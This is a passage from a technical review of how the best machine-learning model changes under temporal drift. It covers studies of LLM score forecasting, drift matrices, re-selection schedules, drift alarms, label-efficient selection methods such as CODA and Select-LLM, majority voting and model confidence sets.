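In the next period, the winner's score falls by 0.011 on average, and another of the ten models scores highest nine times out of ten. The measured regret is also about 0.011, because the later oracle choice is again the highest of ten noisy scores, but the true regret is zero. Even if nothing changed between the periods, a study could therefore report a drop in the winner's score, a 90% rate of selection errors and a regret of about one accuracy point.

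### Nineteen language models on dated questions

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) tests 19 open language models on 12 datasets of dated examples, each covering between 7 and 21 years. The tasks include answering biomedical questions, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. The models stay fixed, so changes in their scores come from the questions.

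For each dataset, the researchers scored every model on each year's examples. They then predicted each model's next score from its earlier ones and chose the model with the highest prediction. Suppose one model scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70 in four successive years, while another scores 0.74 every year. The main predictors would treat the falling model as follows:

- The historical mean, which is the usual way to report a benchmark score, averages all four years and predicts 0.755.
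- Persistence repeats the latest score and predicts 0.70.
- Simple exponential smoothing averages all the scores but gives older ones less weight. If the weight halves with each year of age, it predicts about 0.73.
- Chronos-2 is a neural network trained beforehand on many time series. It has no fixed formula, and it can continue a trend as well as average over it.

The historical mean would choose the falling model, while persistence and smoothing would choose the steady one.

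The table gives the average forecast error in percentage points. The forecasts cover only periods with at least five earlier years, or twelve earlier months, of unbroken scores.

| Predictor | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Better yearly forecasts also led to better choices. Persistence and Chronos-2 both picked the next year's best model more often than the historical mean did, and their advantage grew with the number of candidates. They also roughly halved the share of high-regret choices. The paper shows these rates only as curves, so the gain in selection is harder to state exactly than the gain in forecast error.

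For monthly forecasts, however, persistence had a 19.8% lower error than the historical mean but chose worse models: it found the best one less often and had high regret more often. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each forecast error into the average error over all 19 models and a remainder specific to the model. The shared part cancels when models are compared. Without it, persistence's advantage over the historical mean falls to 3.3%, while that of Chronos-2 falls from 38.2% to 23.3%. Last month's score is a good indicator of whether questions have become harder for all models, but a noisy indicator of which model is best.

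Persistence and Chronos-2 are much closer for yearly forecasts. Without the shared error, persistence improves on the historical mean by 25.5% and Chronos-2 by 23.0%. Someone who chooses once a year therefore gains little from using a forecasting model instead of last year's scores.

### An outdated winner

The worst failure in the study came from a dataset of preprint titles in *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an older benchmark for drift over time. The models had to sort the titles into 172 subject categories. Selecting by historical mean gave Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years with a forecast. In ten of those years, the best model was Qwen3 32B in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen had overtaken Llama, but the average still consisted mostly of results from before the change.

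Choosing the model that did best in the latest year alone would have worked far better than using the usual averaged score, which was right at most once. One model was best in ten of the 11 years, so the previous year's winner must have won again in at least eight of them. The best model here rarely changed from year to year, and most of the selection errors came from averaging over too long a history.

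The researchers also found reversals between thinking and ordinary versions of the same model, between different sizes in one family, between similar models from different families, and between open models and leading closed ones.

Some features of the study limit how far its results apply to other pools. It has labels for every past period, so a choice for next year can rely on complete results for this one. A provider that never gets labels from a new home has no such results to use. The pool also contains 12 versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so a shortlist drawn at random will often include models plainly weaker than the rest. Choosing among a few strong models would be harder.

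Finally, some of the yearly samples are small. The biomedical dataset has 4,067 questions over 12 years, or about 340 a year. If two models disagree on a fifth of a year's questions, the standard error of their gap is about 2.4 points, which is more than the two-point threshold for high regret. On that dataset, noise alone could make some choices appear to have high regret. Most of the other datasets have thousands of examples a year, so the same rate of disagreement gives a standard error of around half a point.

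In a separate experiment in the same paper, researchers trained pairs of language models, one on all web text up to a given year and the other on only the last five years of it. The model that did better in the latest yearly evaluation also did better the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, the model that did better in a five-year-old evaluation was the better one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. On biomedical papers and preprints, old evaluations remained about as reliable as new ones.

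### Neural networks over decades

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, followed neural networks of different designs over much longer periods. The models had to classify school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female, predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and sort preprints from 2000 to 2025 by subject area.

The main tool is the drift matrix, in which entry M(i, j) is the score of a model trained on all data up to period i and tested on period j. The diagonal entry M(i, i) uses held-out data from period i, and entries with j greater than i show how the same model does in later periods. Decay is the diagonal score minus the average later score, or the reverse for measures where lower is better.

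The published matrices include four training cutoffs for each dataset. For each cutoff, the table compares the model that scored best at that point with the model that had the best average score over all later periods. Regret is in accuracy points for portraits, squared error for reviews and AUC points for preprints.

| Data and cutoff | Leader at the cutoff | Later rank | Later regret |
|---|---|---|---|
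| Portraits, 1905 | ResNet-L and ResNet-S (tied) | 3 and 6 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Portraits, 1944 | CNN-M | 3 | 1.5 |
| Portraits, 1978 | ResNet-M | 2 | 1.0 |
| Portraits, 2012 | CNN-L and CNN-M (tied) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Reviews, early 2014 | TX-M | 1 | 0 |
| Reviews, early 2017 | TX-S | 1 | 0 |
| Reviews, early 2020 | BiLSTM-M | 1 | 0 |
| Reviews, early 2023 | BiGRU-S | 2 | 0.026 |
| Preprints, 2000 | TextCNN-L | 3 | 0.1 |
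| Preprints, 2008 | BiLSTM-M | 4 | 0.4 |
| Preprints, 2016 | BiLSTM-M and BiGRU-S (tied) | 1 | 0 |
| Preprints, 2024 | TX-M and BiLSTM-M (tied) | 1 | 0 |

The best model in validation was still the best, or tied for best, in six of the 12 cases. A random pick from pools of 19 to 21 models would have been best, or tied for best, about 8% of the time. When the validation leader was no longer the best, it usually stayed near the top, and the regret was never more than 1.5 points or about 4% of the squared error.

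Holzinger and Colletti draw a more worrying lesson, that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. That is true of decay, the accuracy a model loses over time, but a model that decays more can still be more accurate later. On portraits, the convolutional network CNN-L lost 13.7 points on average, while the small plain network MLP-S lost only 7.1. CNN-L still had the highest later accuracy of all 21 models, 79.0%, and MLP-S had only 62.3%. Choosing the network with the smallest decay would have meant giving up almost 17 points of later accuracy.

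The averages over later periods hide some changes in ranking. On portraits, the leading designs lost their advantage in the most distant years, when every model performed about as well as guessing. On reviews, the recurrent networks trained only up to early 2014 at first had slightly lower error than the simplest networks, which ignore word order, but later had higher error (1.10 compared with 0.99). With the 2017, 2020 and 2023 cutoffs, the recurrent networks kept their lower error.

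### Forecasting models that are nearly tied

The lowest rates of the chosen model staying the best come from forecasting. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) gave 50 models the first 70% of each of 3,111 time series and used ten procedures, such as cross-validation, to choose among them. Depending on the procedure, the chosen model was the best on the remaining 30% in only 7% to 10% of cases, compared with 2% for a random choice. Yet its error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's, although the gap was considerably larger for shorter series.

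An August 2026 audit of forecasts for nine Chinese index funds shows a similar pattern with fewer candidates. Five models predicted daily returns, and the one with the lowest error over a validation year was selected for the next year. From 2020 to 2024, the selected model was the best of the five in 15 of 45 cases, or 33%, compared with 20% by chance. Shuffling the model names produced a rate this high about 5% of the time, so even that small advantage is uncertain. The average correlation between the models' rankings in the two years was 0.090, and in 2025 the selected model was best for only two of the nine funds.

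The chosen model's error was only 0.33% higher than the best model's, but this small gap is weak evidence that validation chose well. Always predicting a return of zero gave a slightly lower error than the chosen models did, so there was hardly any skill to lose by choosing badly.

In the audit, the models also predicted how much prices would move, regardless of direction. For the daily range between the highest and lowest price, the rank correlation rose to 0.631, but the best model in validation stayed the best in only 8 of 45 cases, fewer than expected by chance. The models kept roughly the same order, but the top one often changed. Rank correlation can therefore be a poor guide to selection over time, as it was for label-free scores.

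### The rates side by side

To compare pools of different sizes, the table includes a corrected rate:

corrected rate = (share still best − chance) / (1 − chance)

This measure is 0 if the validation winner is still the best model later no more often than a random pick would be, and 1 if it always is. The 72% for household traffic is the earlier rough estimate, based on the best model changing in nine runs in ten. The true figure could be from 10% to 87%.

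| Setting | Candidates | Later period | Still best | Chance | Corrected rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household traffic | 5 | Next 17 days | About 72% | 20% | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Web text or papers, latest evaluation | 2 | Next year | 97% | 50% | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Web text, old evaluation | 2 | Five years on | 51% | 50% | 0.02 | Not reported |
| Neural network designs | 19–21 | All later periods | 50% | 8% | 0.46 | At most 1.5 points or 4% of error |
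| Index funds, returns | 5 | Next year | 33% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.33% of error |
| Index funds, price range | 5 | Next year | 18% | 20% | −0.03 | Not reported |
| 3,111 time series | 50 | Last 30% of series | 7–10% | 2% | 0.05–0.08 | 0.28–0.58% of error |

The corrected rate ranges from roughly zero to almost one and depends heavily on the pool of candidate models, so no single figure describes how often the best model in validation stays the best. In the forecasting studies, the candidates were so close that the best one changed easily, and the change made little difference to performance. The neural network designs differed by tens of points, so the best one often stayed the best even over a much longer gap in time.

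Noise probably accounts for part of the low rates, but most of the studies don't show how much. The index-fund audit comes closest, with a test that drops a model only when the validation data show it to be worse than the others. In 38 of the 45 cases, the test kept all five models. The data usually gave no firm reason to prefer the winner, so another model doing better later is weak evidence of drift.

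Holzinger and Colletti averaged each score over three or five training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from a small test set. All their accuracies for 1905 are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test set had very few portraits and that the reversal that year means little. The 2012 scores would fit a test set of as few as 38 portraits, so one portrait could change a model's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

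Thomas and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, to check whether noise explained why older scores predict less well. They cut every month down to 32 problems and repeated this 1,000 times. Year-old scores still predicted the next month much worse than recent ones did, so noise doesn't explain the difference. This check didn't cover the selection rates.

A direct control would be to split the validation period randomly into two halves and count how often the best model in one half is also the best in the other. If the best model changes more often in a later period of the same size, the extra changes would be due to drift. The earlier experiment with missing sensor data had a comparable control, which accounted for roughly half of the regret.

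### A harder period or a new order

If every model's score falls by the same amount, their order stays the same, as in the three-model example. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) extends this to any shift that applies the same increasing function to every score. For example, if every accuracy falls to 80% of its old value, models at 0.90 and 0.80 keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so noise can reverse the order a little more easily.

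Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, measure how much of a fall in accuracy is due to harder data. They divide an old model's accuracy on later periods by the accuracy of the same kind of model retrained on each of those periods. Around 1970, one of their yearbook classifiers was 99% accurate in its own period and 77% accurate afterwards, but the ratio was about 0.90, so a retrained model would have reached only about 86%. Of the 22-point fall, about 13 points came from portraits that were harder to classify and 9 from the model being out of date.

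The ratio compares a model with its own retrained version rather than with the other finished models, which are the comparison for regret. Those other models may be equally out of date, so even the 9 points aren't evidence of a wrong choice.

Earlier benchmark work mainly measured how far performance falls over time. Yao and colleagues tested 13 training methods on five datasets and found an average drop of 20% between data from the training years and later data. That figure can't be taken as a typical rate of drift, because they included only datasets where performance dropped a lot and did so gradually. It is also little evidence about selection, because none of the more elaborate methods was substantially better than ordinary training. Someone who had simply used ordinary training would have lost little by not choosing among them.

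Medical studies also tend to report how far performance falls, and when they compare several models, the models often change in similar ways. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, that Davis and colleagues trained on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. Up to 2012, the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common. A hospital would have needed to recalibrate whichever model it had chosen, but these changes gave it no clear reason to switch to another.

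A study of one model can't detect a reversal. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients in 2017–2019 than in its own period. Another model might have done worse, so this decline doesn't show whether the ranking changed. The same limitation applies when researchers test only the best models on later data. In *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, researchers took the best machine-learning models for predicting deaths after hip surgery in 2011–2017 and applied them to patients from 2018–2020. They could compare these models with logistic regression, but not with the machine-learning models that had done worse in the original comparison.

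In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained one model on each year of Hong Kong intensive-care data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2013 model predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.8809, and the newest scored 0.8783. Always using the newest model would have given an AUC 0.0026 below the best, a difference that may be noise. The oldest model scored 0.8516, so a hospital that never replaced it would have had an AUC about 0.03 below the best.

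### When the order does change

The best model in validation most often loses its place when the scores were close. In a satellite-image test, Iovine and colleagues compared six training methods for identifying land use. In the training period, the leader was 32.8% accurate and fine-tuning, which keeps updating one model on new data, was 32.5% accurate. In later years, the leader's accuracy fell to 21.3% and the fine-tuned model's to 27.1%. The original lead of 0.3 points could easily have been noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the later deficit of 5.8 points. On portraits, the leader also lost its place, but by only 0.4 points.

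Longer gaps make reversals more likely, though not in every field. On LiveCodeBench, the average error from using an old score as a forecast rose from 8.2 points when the score was one month old to 18.7 points when it was a year old. Part of that error is shared by all the models, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. In the two-candidate experiment, which avoids this problem, the chance that the earlier winner was still the better model fell from nearly certain to about even on general web text but barely changed on scientific papers. So the age of the labels matters less than how much the field has changed.

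The third circumstance is that the models in the pool rely on different features. The leading model on the satellite data combined image features learned without labels with a classifier designed for data streams, while most of its rivals were versions of one network trained in different ways. In TabReD, the ranking also changed between very different methods, tree-based models and neural networks. Similar models can be safer to choose among because drift tends to hurt them equally, but there is also less to gain from choosing, as with the nearly identical models in cloud operations.

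Among the portrait models with the 1944 cutoff, CLIP, a large network pretrained on pictures and captions, was 6.4 points ahead of the plain network MLP-L at the cutoff but 4.7 points behind it on average in later years. The six convolutional and residual networks, which all build their answers from small local patterns, lost between 15.5 and 17.4 points, so drift could not overturn a two-point lead within that group. Across all 21 models, the losses ranged from 7.9 to 25.2 points, so drift could overturn a lead of up to 17 points.

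## Choosing again, labelling a few cases, or combining models

Drift can change which model performs best, even after a careful choice. Choosing again as new labels arrive, labelling a few well-chosen inputs, or using several models instead of one can limit the loss. Choosing again takes computing time and causes disruption, labelling takes experts' time, and combining models requires running all of them.

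### How often to choose again

If labels keep arriving, the simplest policy is to choose again on a fixed schedule. In the study of household traffic, daily re-selection raised accuracy by at most about one point. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested schedules on a much larger scale, with 47,982 monthly series from a forecasting competition. The candidates were up to twelve versions of exponential smoothing, which differ in how they handle trends and seasons. Katz refitted the current version every month and varied only how often the version was re-selected. The table covers 36 months of forecasts, each three months ahead.

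| When to choose again | Choices per series | Extra error compared with monthly choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 36 | – |
| Every 4 months | 9 | 0.00% |
| Every 8 months | 5 | 0.06% |
| Every 12 months | 3 | 0.22% |
| Never | 1 | 0.87% |
| When a rival is far ahead, or after 8 months | 5.1 | 0.22% |

Choosing three times a year worked as well as choosing every month. Even never choosing again made results less than 1% worse, but monthly refitting kept every version up to date. A model that nobody refits could fall further behind.

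The last row is a trigger that compares the current version with the best rival every six months, using the latest 12 months, and switches if the rival's lead is large enough. With the most sensitive settings, it raised the error by up to 3.4%. The best rival's measured lead is too high on average, like the winning scores in the previous section. Katz got better results by using the lead only to decide when to choose again, and then choosing with a standard criterion on all 36 months of history. That version slightly beat the eight-month schedule at all five forecast lengths, from three to 18 months.

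Katz also gives a rule for deciding whether a new choice is worth its cost. If q is the probability that the current model is inadequate, b the loss per month that a switch would then avoid, K the number of months it would last and c the cost of switching, the rule is to switch when

q × K × b > c

With a 30% probability, 12 months and a loss of $1,000 a month, switching is worthwhile if it costs less than $3,600. The value of b has to reflect the model the procedure would actually pick, which may not be the best one.

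### Window length, delay and needless switching

The length of the window of past labels also determines how soon re-selection switches models after a reversal. In the earlier example, A and B disagree on a tenth of inputs, and A's lead of 0.04 becomes a deficit of 0.04 when the rules change. Suppose labels for 100 randomly chosen inputs arrive each month, and someone picks the model with more correct answers over the whole window.

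| Window | Average delay after a reversal | Wrong picks in stable months, true lead 0.04 | Wrong picks in stable months, true lead 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 10% | 38% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1.4% | 29% |
| 11 months | 6 months | Under 0.01% | 15% |

Accuracy is 0.04 lower in every month that the wrong model is used. If the order of the models reverses once every few years, the three-month window loses the least accuracy of the three windows. The one-month window would do better only if the order reversed about once a year or more often.

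With a true lead of 0.01, using the one-month window would mean switching models in almost half of all months. These switches hardly affect accuracy, but each may require testing, approval and changes to other software. Requiring a minimum lead before switching prevents most of them but lengthens the delay before a switch.

Retraining models on a new window of data may call for choosing between them again. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) compared linear, tree-based and neural models and found that changing only the length of their training history can reverse their ranking.

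### Why a drift alarm on the inputs is a poor trigger

Without labels, a company may rely on a drift alarm, which compares recent inputs with older ones and sends a warning when they differ. The alarm misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this the fundamental limitation of detectors without labels. In *What Changed?* (2026), a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones detected covariate shift within 1,000 samples but missed every concept change in two standard test streams.

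Input alarms also go off when there is no reason to switch models. A change in the inputs may lower every candidate's accuracy equally or leave it unchanged. Repeated testing adds false alarms. If a daily test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Dividing the 5% by 30 lowers that chance to about 5%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a shift of three standard errors on a given day from 85% to 44%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulations of 30-day monitoring. One common index of input drift gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

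Alarms based on a model's errors can detect concept drift, but they need labels and can be unreliable. In *What Changed?*, the well-known DDM alarm went off at its default settings in 80% of the runs where nothing changed.

Some label-free detectors do better in a particular application. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) presents two that raised no false alarms on a dataset for locating wireless devices. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false alarms, were 0.94 and 0.88, compared with 0.70 for DDM. However, these detectors signalled when to retrain a single model, not when to switch to another candidate.

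*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors mostly measures delays and false alarms rather than the benefit of responding. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) did measure that benefit in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, for a model that predicts loan defaults. Over nine years, the model's average AUC was 0.661 with yearly retraining, 0.608 with none, and 0.641 with a policy that retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. At the prices they assumed, that policy cost 12 units and yearly retraining cost 45. They set the policy's thresholds using the same nine years, so a lender who had to set them in advance would probably gain less.

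After an input alarm, checking how often the models disagree on the new inputs is useful and takes little effort, because the disagreement rate limits how much switching models could help. If the rate is high, a few labels can show which model is right.

### Where to spend a few labels

In the earlier case, A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and A is right on 70 of those 100. If we label 30 inputs at random, only about three will be ones they disagree on, and choosing the model with more right answers will pick A about 75% of the time. If we label 30 inputs they disagree on, the same rule will pick A more than 99% of the time. Getting 30 such inputs by random sampling would take about 300 labels.

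With more than two candidates, it also matters which models disagree. The Model Selector method (Okanovic and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running probability that each model is the best. After each label, it multiplies the probability of every model that answered correctly by a fixed factor, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the factor is 3, and the current probabilities are 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C. On one yes-or-no input, A and B answer "yes" and C answers "no". On another, A answers "yes" and B and C answer "no". The pool splits two against one both times, but labelling the second input would lower the entropy of the three probabilities by 0.19 bits on average, compared with 0.07 for the first. A label for the first input mainly helps to test C, which is already unlikely to be the best model.

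### CODA step by step

Model Selector starts by treating all models as equally likely to be the best, and it uses one factor for every class. CODA, the method of Kay and colleagues, replaces both simplifications with a confusion matrix for each model:

1. Fill in the matrices using the consensus prior described earlier, which needs no true labels.
2. Calculate the probability that each model is the best. The matrices are uncertain, so each model has a range of plausible accuracies instead of a single number.
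3. For each unlabelled input, try out every possible label. Update the matrices as if that label were correct, recalculate the probabilities from step 2, and measure their entropy. Average the results, giving more weight to the likelier labels.
4. Have an expert label the input with the largest expected fall in entropy.
5. Add a small amount to the matching cell of every model's matrix, and return to step 2.

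At any point, the current choice is the model with the highest probability of being the best. For model k, this probability is

P(k is best) = ∫ fₖ(x) ∏ Fₗ(x) dx

where fₖ(x) is the density of model k's plausible accuracies at x, Fₗ(x) is the probability that model l's accuracy is below x, and the product runs over all the other models. A model with a slightly lower average but a wide range can still have a good chance of being the best, so labels that narrow its range are valuable.

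Kay and colleagues tested CODA on the 26 tasks described earlier. The model it chose came within one point of the best model's accuracy with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. CODA's total regret over the first 100 labels was lower than Model Selector's on 19 tasks. The table averages their published regrets over the tasks, in percentage points.

| Inputs to label | After 50 labels | After 100 labels | After 100 labels, without the grammar task |
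|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Where the pool disagrees most | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Model Selector's choice | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CODA's choice | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

With CODA, 50 labels removed about three quarters of the average regret left by the consensus prior alone. Labelling the inputs on which the whole pool of models disagreed most was hardly better than labelling random inputs. Some of those disagreements probably involve models that have no chance of being the best.

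CODA failed badly on one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Its regret was 0.4 points after 50 labels and 56 points after 100. After about 70 labels, it had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same, usually wrong, answer. CODA had estimated the two classes to be more evenly balanced than they were, which made this model look good. A regret of 56 points means the model was at most 44% accurate. Testing the final choice on about 20 randomly chosen labelled sentences would probably have revealed the problem.

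### Labels for language models

CODA needs a fixed list of classes, so it can't compare free-text answers. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, replace matching classes with a similarity score between texts. Their method, Select-LLM, picks the question q with the lowest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(answer of j to q, answer of k to q)

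where pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best and s is the similarity of two answers. This favours questions that the likeliest candidates answer differently. A person then writes a reference answer, and models with answers closer to it become more probable.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with existing outputs from 156 models. On every dataset, it found the best model with fewer reference answers than the strongest competing method, up to 81.8% fewer. The method depends heavily on the similarity score. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share most of their words, so a score based on matching words could cause the method to skip a question where the models contradict each other.

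### How long the labels stay useful

Neither set of experiments included drift. The researchers drew the labels from the same fixed collection of inputs on which they measured regret, so the results don't show how well the chosen model would do a year later.

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but the new inputs may contain a different mix of disagreements between the models. Under concept drift, some of the old labels are wrong. CODA does not give older labels less weight, so after a change someone would have to discount them or start again. Adding a new model to the pool also makes old labels less useful, because it may disagree with the others on inputs that nobody has labelled.

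How long a label stays useful depends on the field, as the earlier comparison of web text with scientific papers showed. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* also tested language models adapted to preprints from different years. The model adapted to the newest preprints was best for the following year in only 12 of 18 cases. Choosing the model that scored best on the current year's preprints reduced average regret in the following year by 87%.

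Checking an old choice can take very few labels. Suppose A used to be right on 70% of the inputs where it and B disagree, and is now right on 30%. If 15 of these inputs are newly labelled, B will match more of the labels than A about 95% of the time. Repeating this check on a schedule can detect concept drift that an alarm based only on inputs would miss.

### When a vote beats the best model

Taking a vote or an average avoids having to choose one model, but it doesn't always beat the best single model. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. The models' errors are independent except in the last row, where the two weaker models are both wrong on 12% of inputs instead of 4%.

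| Accuracies in the pool | Best model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.896 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.928 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.868 |
| 0.90 and four at 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.786 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, shared errors | 0.90 | 0.864 |

With three models, the vote differs from the best model only when the other two both contradict it. Voting therefore helps if those two are right more often than the best model in such cases. If the other two have the same accuracy a, the best has accuracy b and errors are independent, the condition is

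(a / (1 − a))² > b / (1 − b)

If three models make errors independently and the best has an accuracy of 0.90, the other two must each be above 0.75 for a majority vote to beat it. If the models tend to make the same errors, the other two must be more accurate than that. In the earlier studies of Colombian law questions and of nine language-model judges, the majority vote usually did worse than the best single model.

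However, someone without labels can't be sure of choosing the best model. In the pool with accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70, a selection method must pick the best model at least 84% of the time to match the vote's accuracy of 0.868. If drift later swaps the accuracies of two models, the vote stays at 0.868, while the chosen model may drop from 0.90 to 0.70. A vote is most useful when the candidates are similar in accuracy, make different mistakes and are hard to rank. Removing clearly weak models first matters more than finding the best one. A vote doesn't protect against drift that harms most of the pool in the same way.

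Weighting the votes by recent accuracy again requires choosing a window length. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) simulated five combined models under sudden, gradual and recurring drift, and changing the weights slowly gave the lowest regret in every case. But it measured regret against the best fixed weights for the whole period, a comparison that favours slow changes.

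### Keeping a set of models

Another option is to keep every model that might be the best. A model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, starts with the whole pool and tests whether all the models could be equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, but only for the period the data came from.

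Li and Zheng (2025), in *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, extend this to the next period with their Model Prediction Set. They combine confidence sets with conformal inference, a family of methods that adjust predictions according to how often earlier ones were wrong. In each period, the procedure does the following:

1. Collect every model's loss and identify the model that was best in this period.
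2. Check whether the previous set contained it. If not, raise the penalty for misses, and otherwise lower it slightly.
3. Build confidence sets at several levels of strictness. Choose the level that gives the best balance between a small set and few misses, judging by the last 100 to 500 periods.
4. If the penalty has reached its maximum, keep every model.

With the recommended settings, a penalty that starts halfway reaches its maximum after four misses in a row. This safeguard makes it possible to guarantee that, for any data, the share of misses over T periods differs from the target by at most 6/T. With a target of 20%, between 14% and 26% of the first 100 sets will miss the best model.

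The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses can cluster in a crisis, when the choice matters most. A method could also satisfy the guarantee by keeping every model most of the time, so the size of the sets is just as important. The best model of a single day may have been lucky, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean a large regret.

Li and Zheng tested the method with ten forecasting models on the daily oil temperature of an electrical transformer and on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. The share of misses stayed close to the 20% target on both. Ordinary confidence sets kept all ten models throughout the VIX test and in the later part of the oil test, so they were no help in choosing. Li and Zheng report sets with close to one model, but these are the smallest sets in each stretch of 20 days, so the set on a typical day was larger.

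Each update took about 26 seconds on a server with 128 processor cores, and the time rises steeply with the number of models. The method also needs every model's loss in every period, so all the candidates have to keep running and the labels have to arrive on time. Where they do, a cautious team could use the set to decide when to choose again, switching only when the current model drops out of it. Li and Zheng don't test this use.
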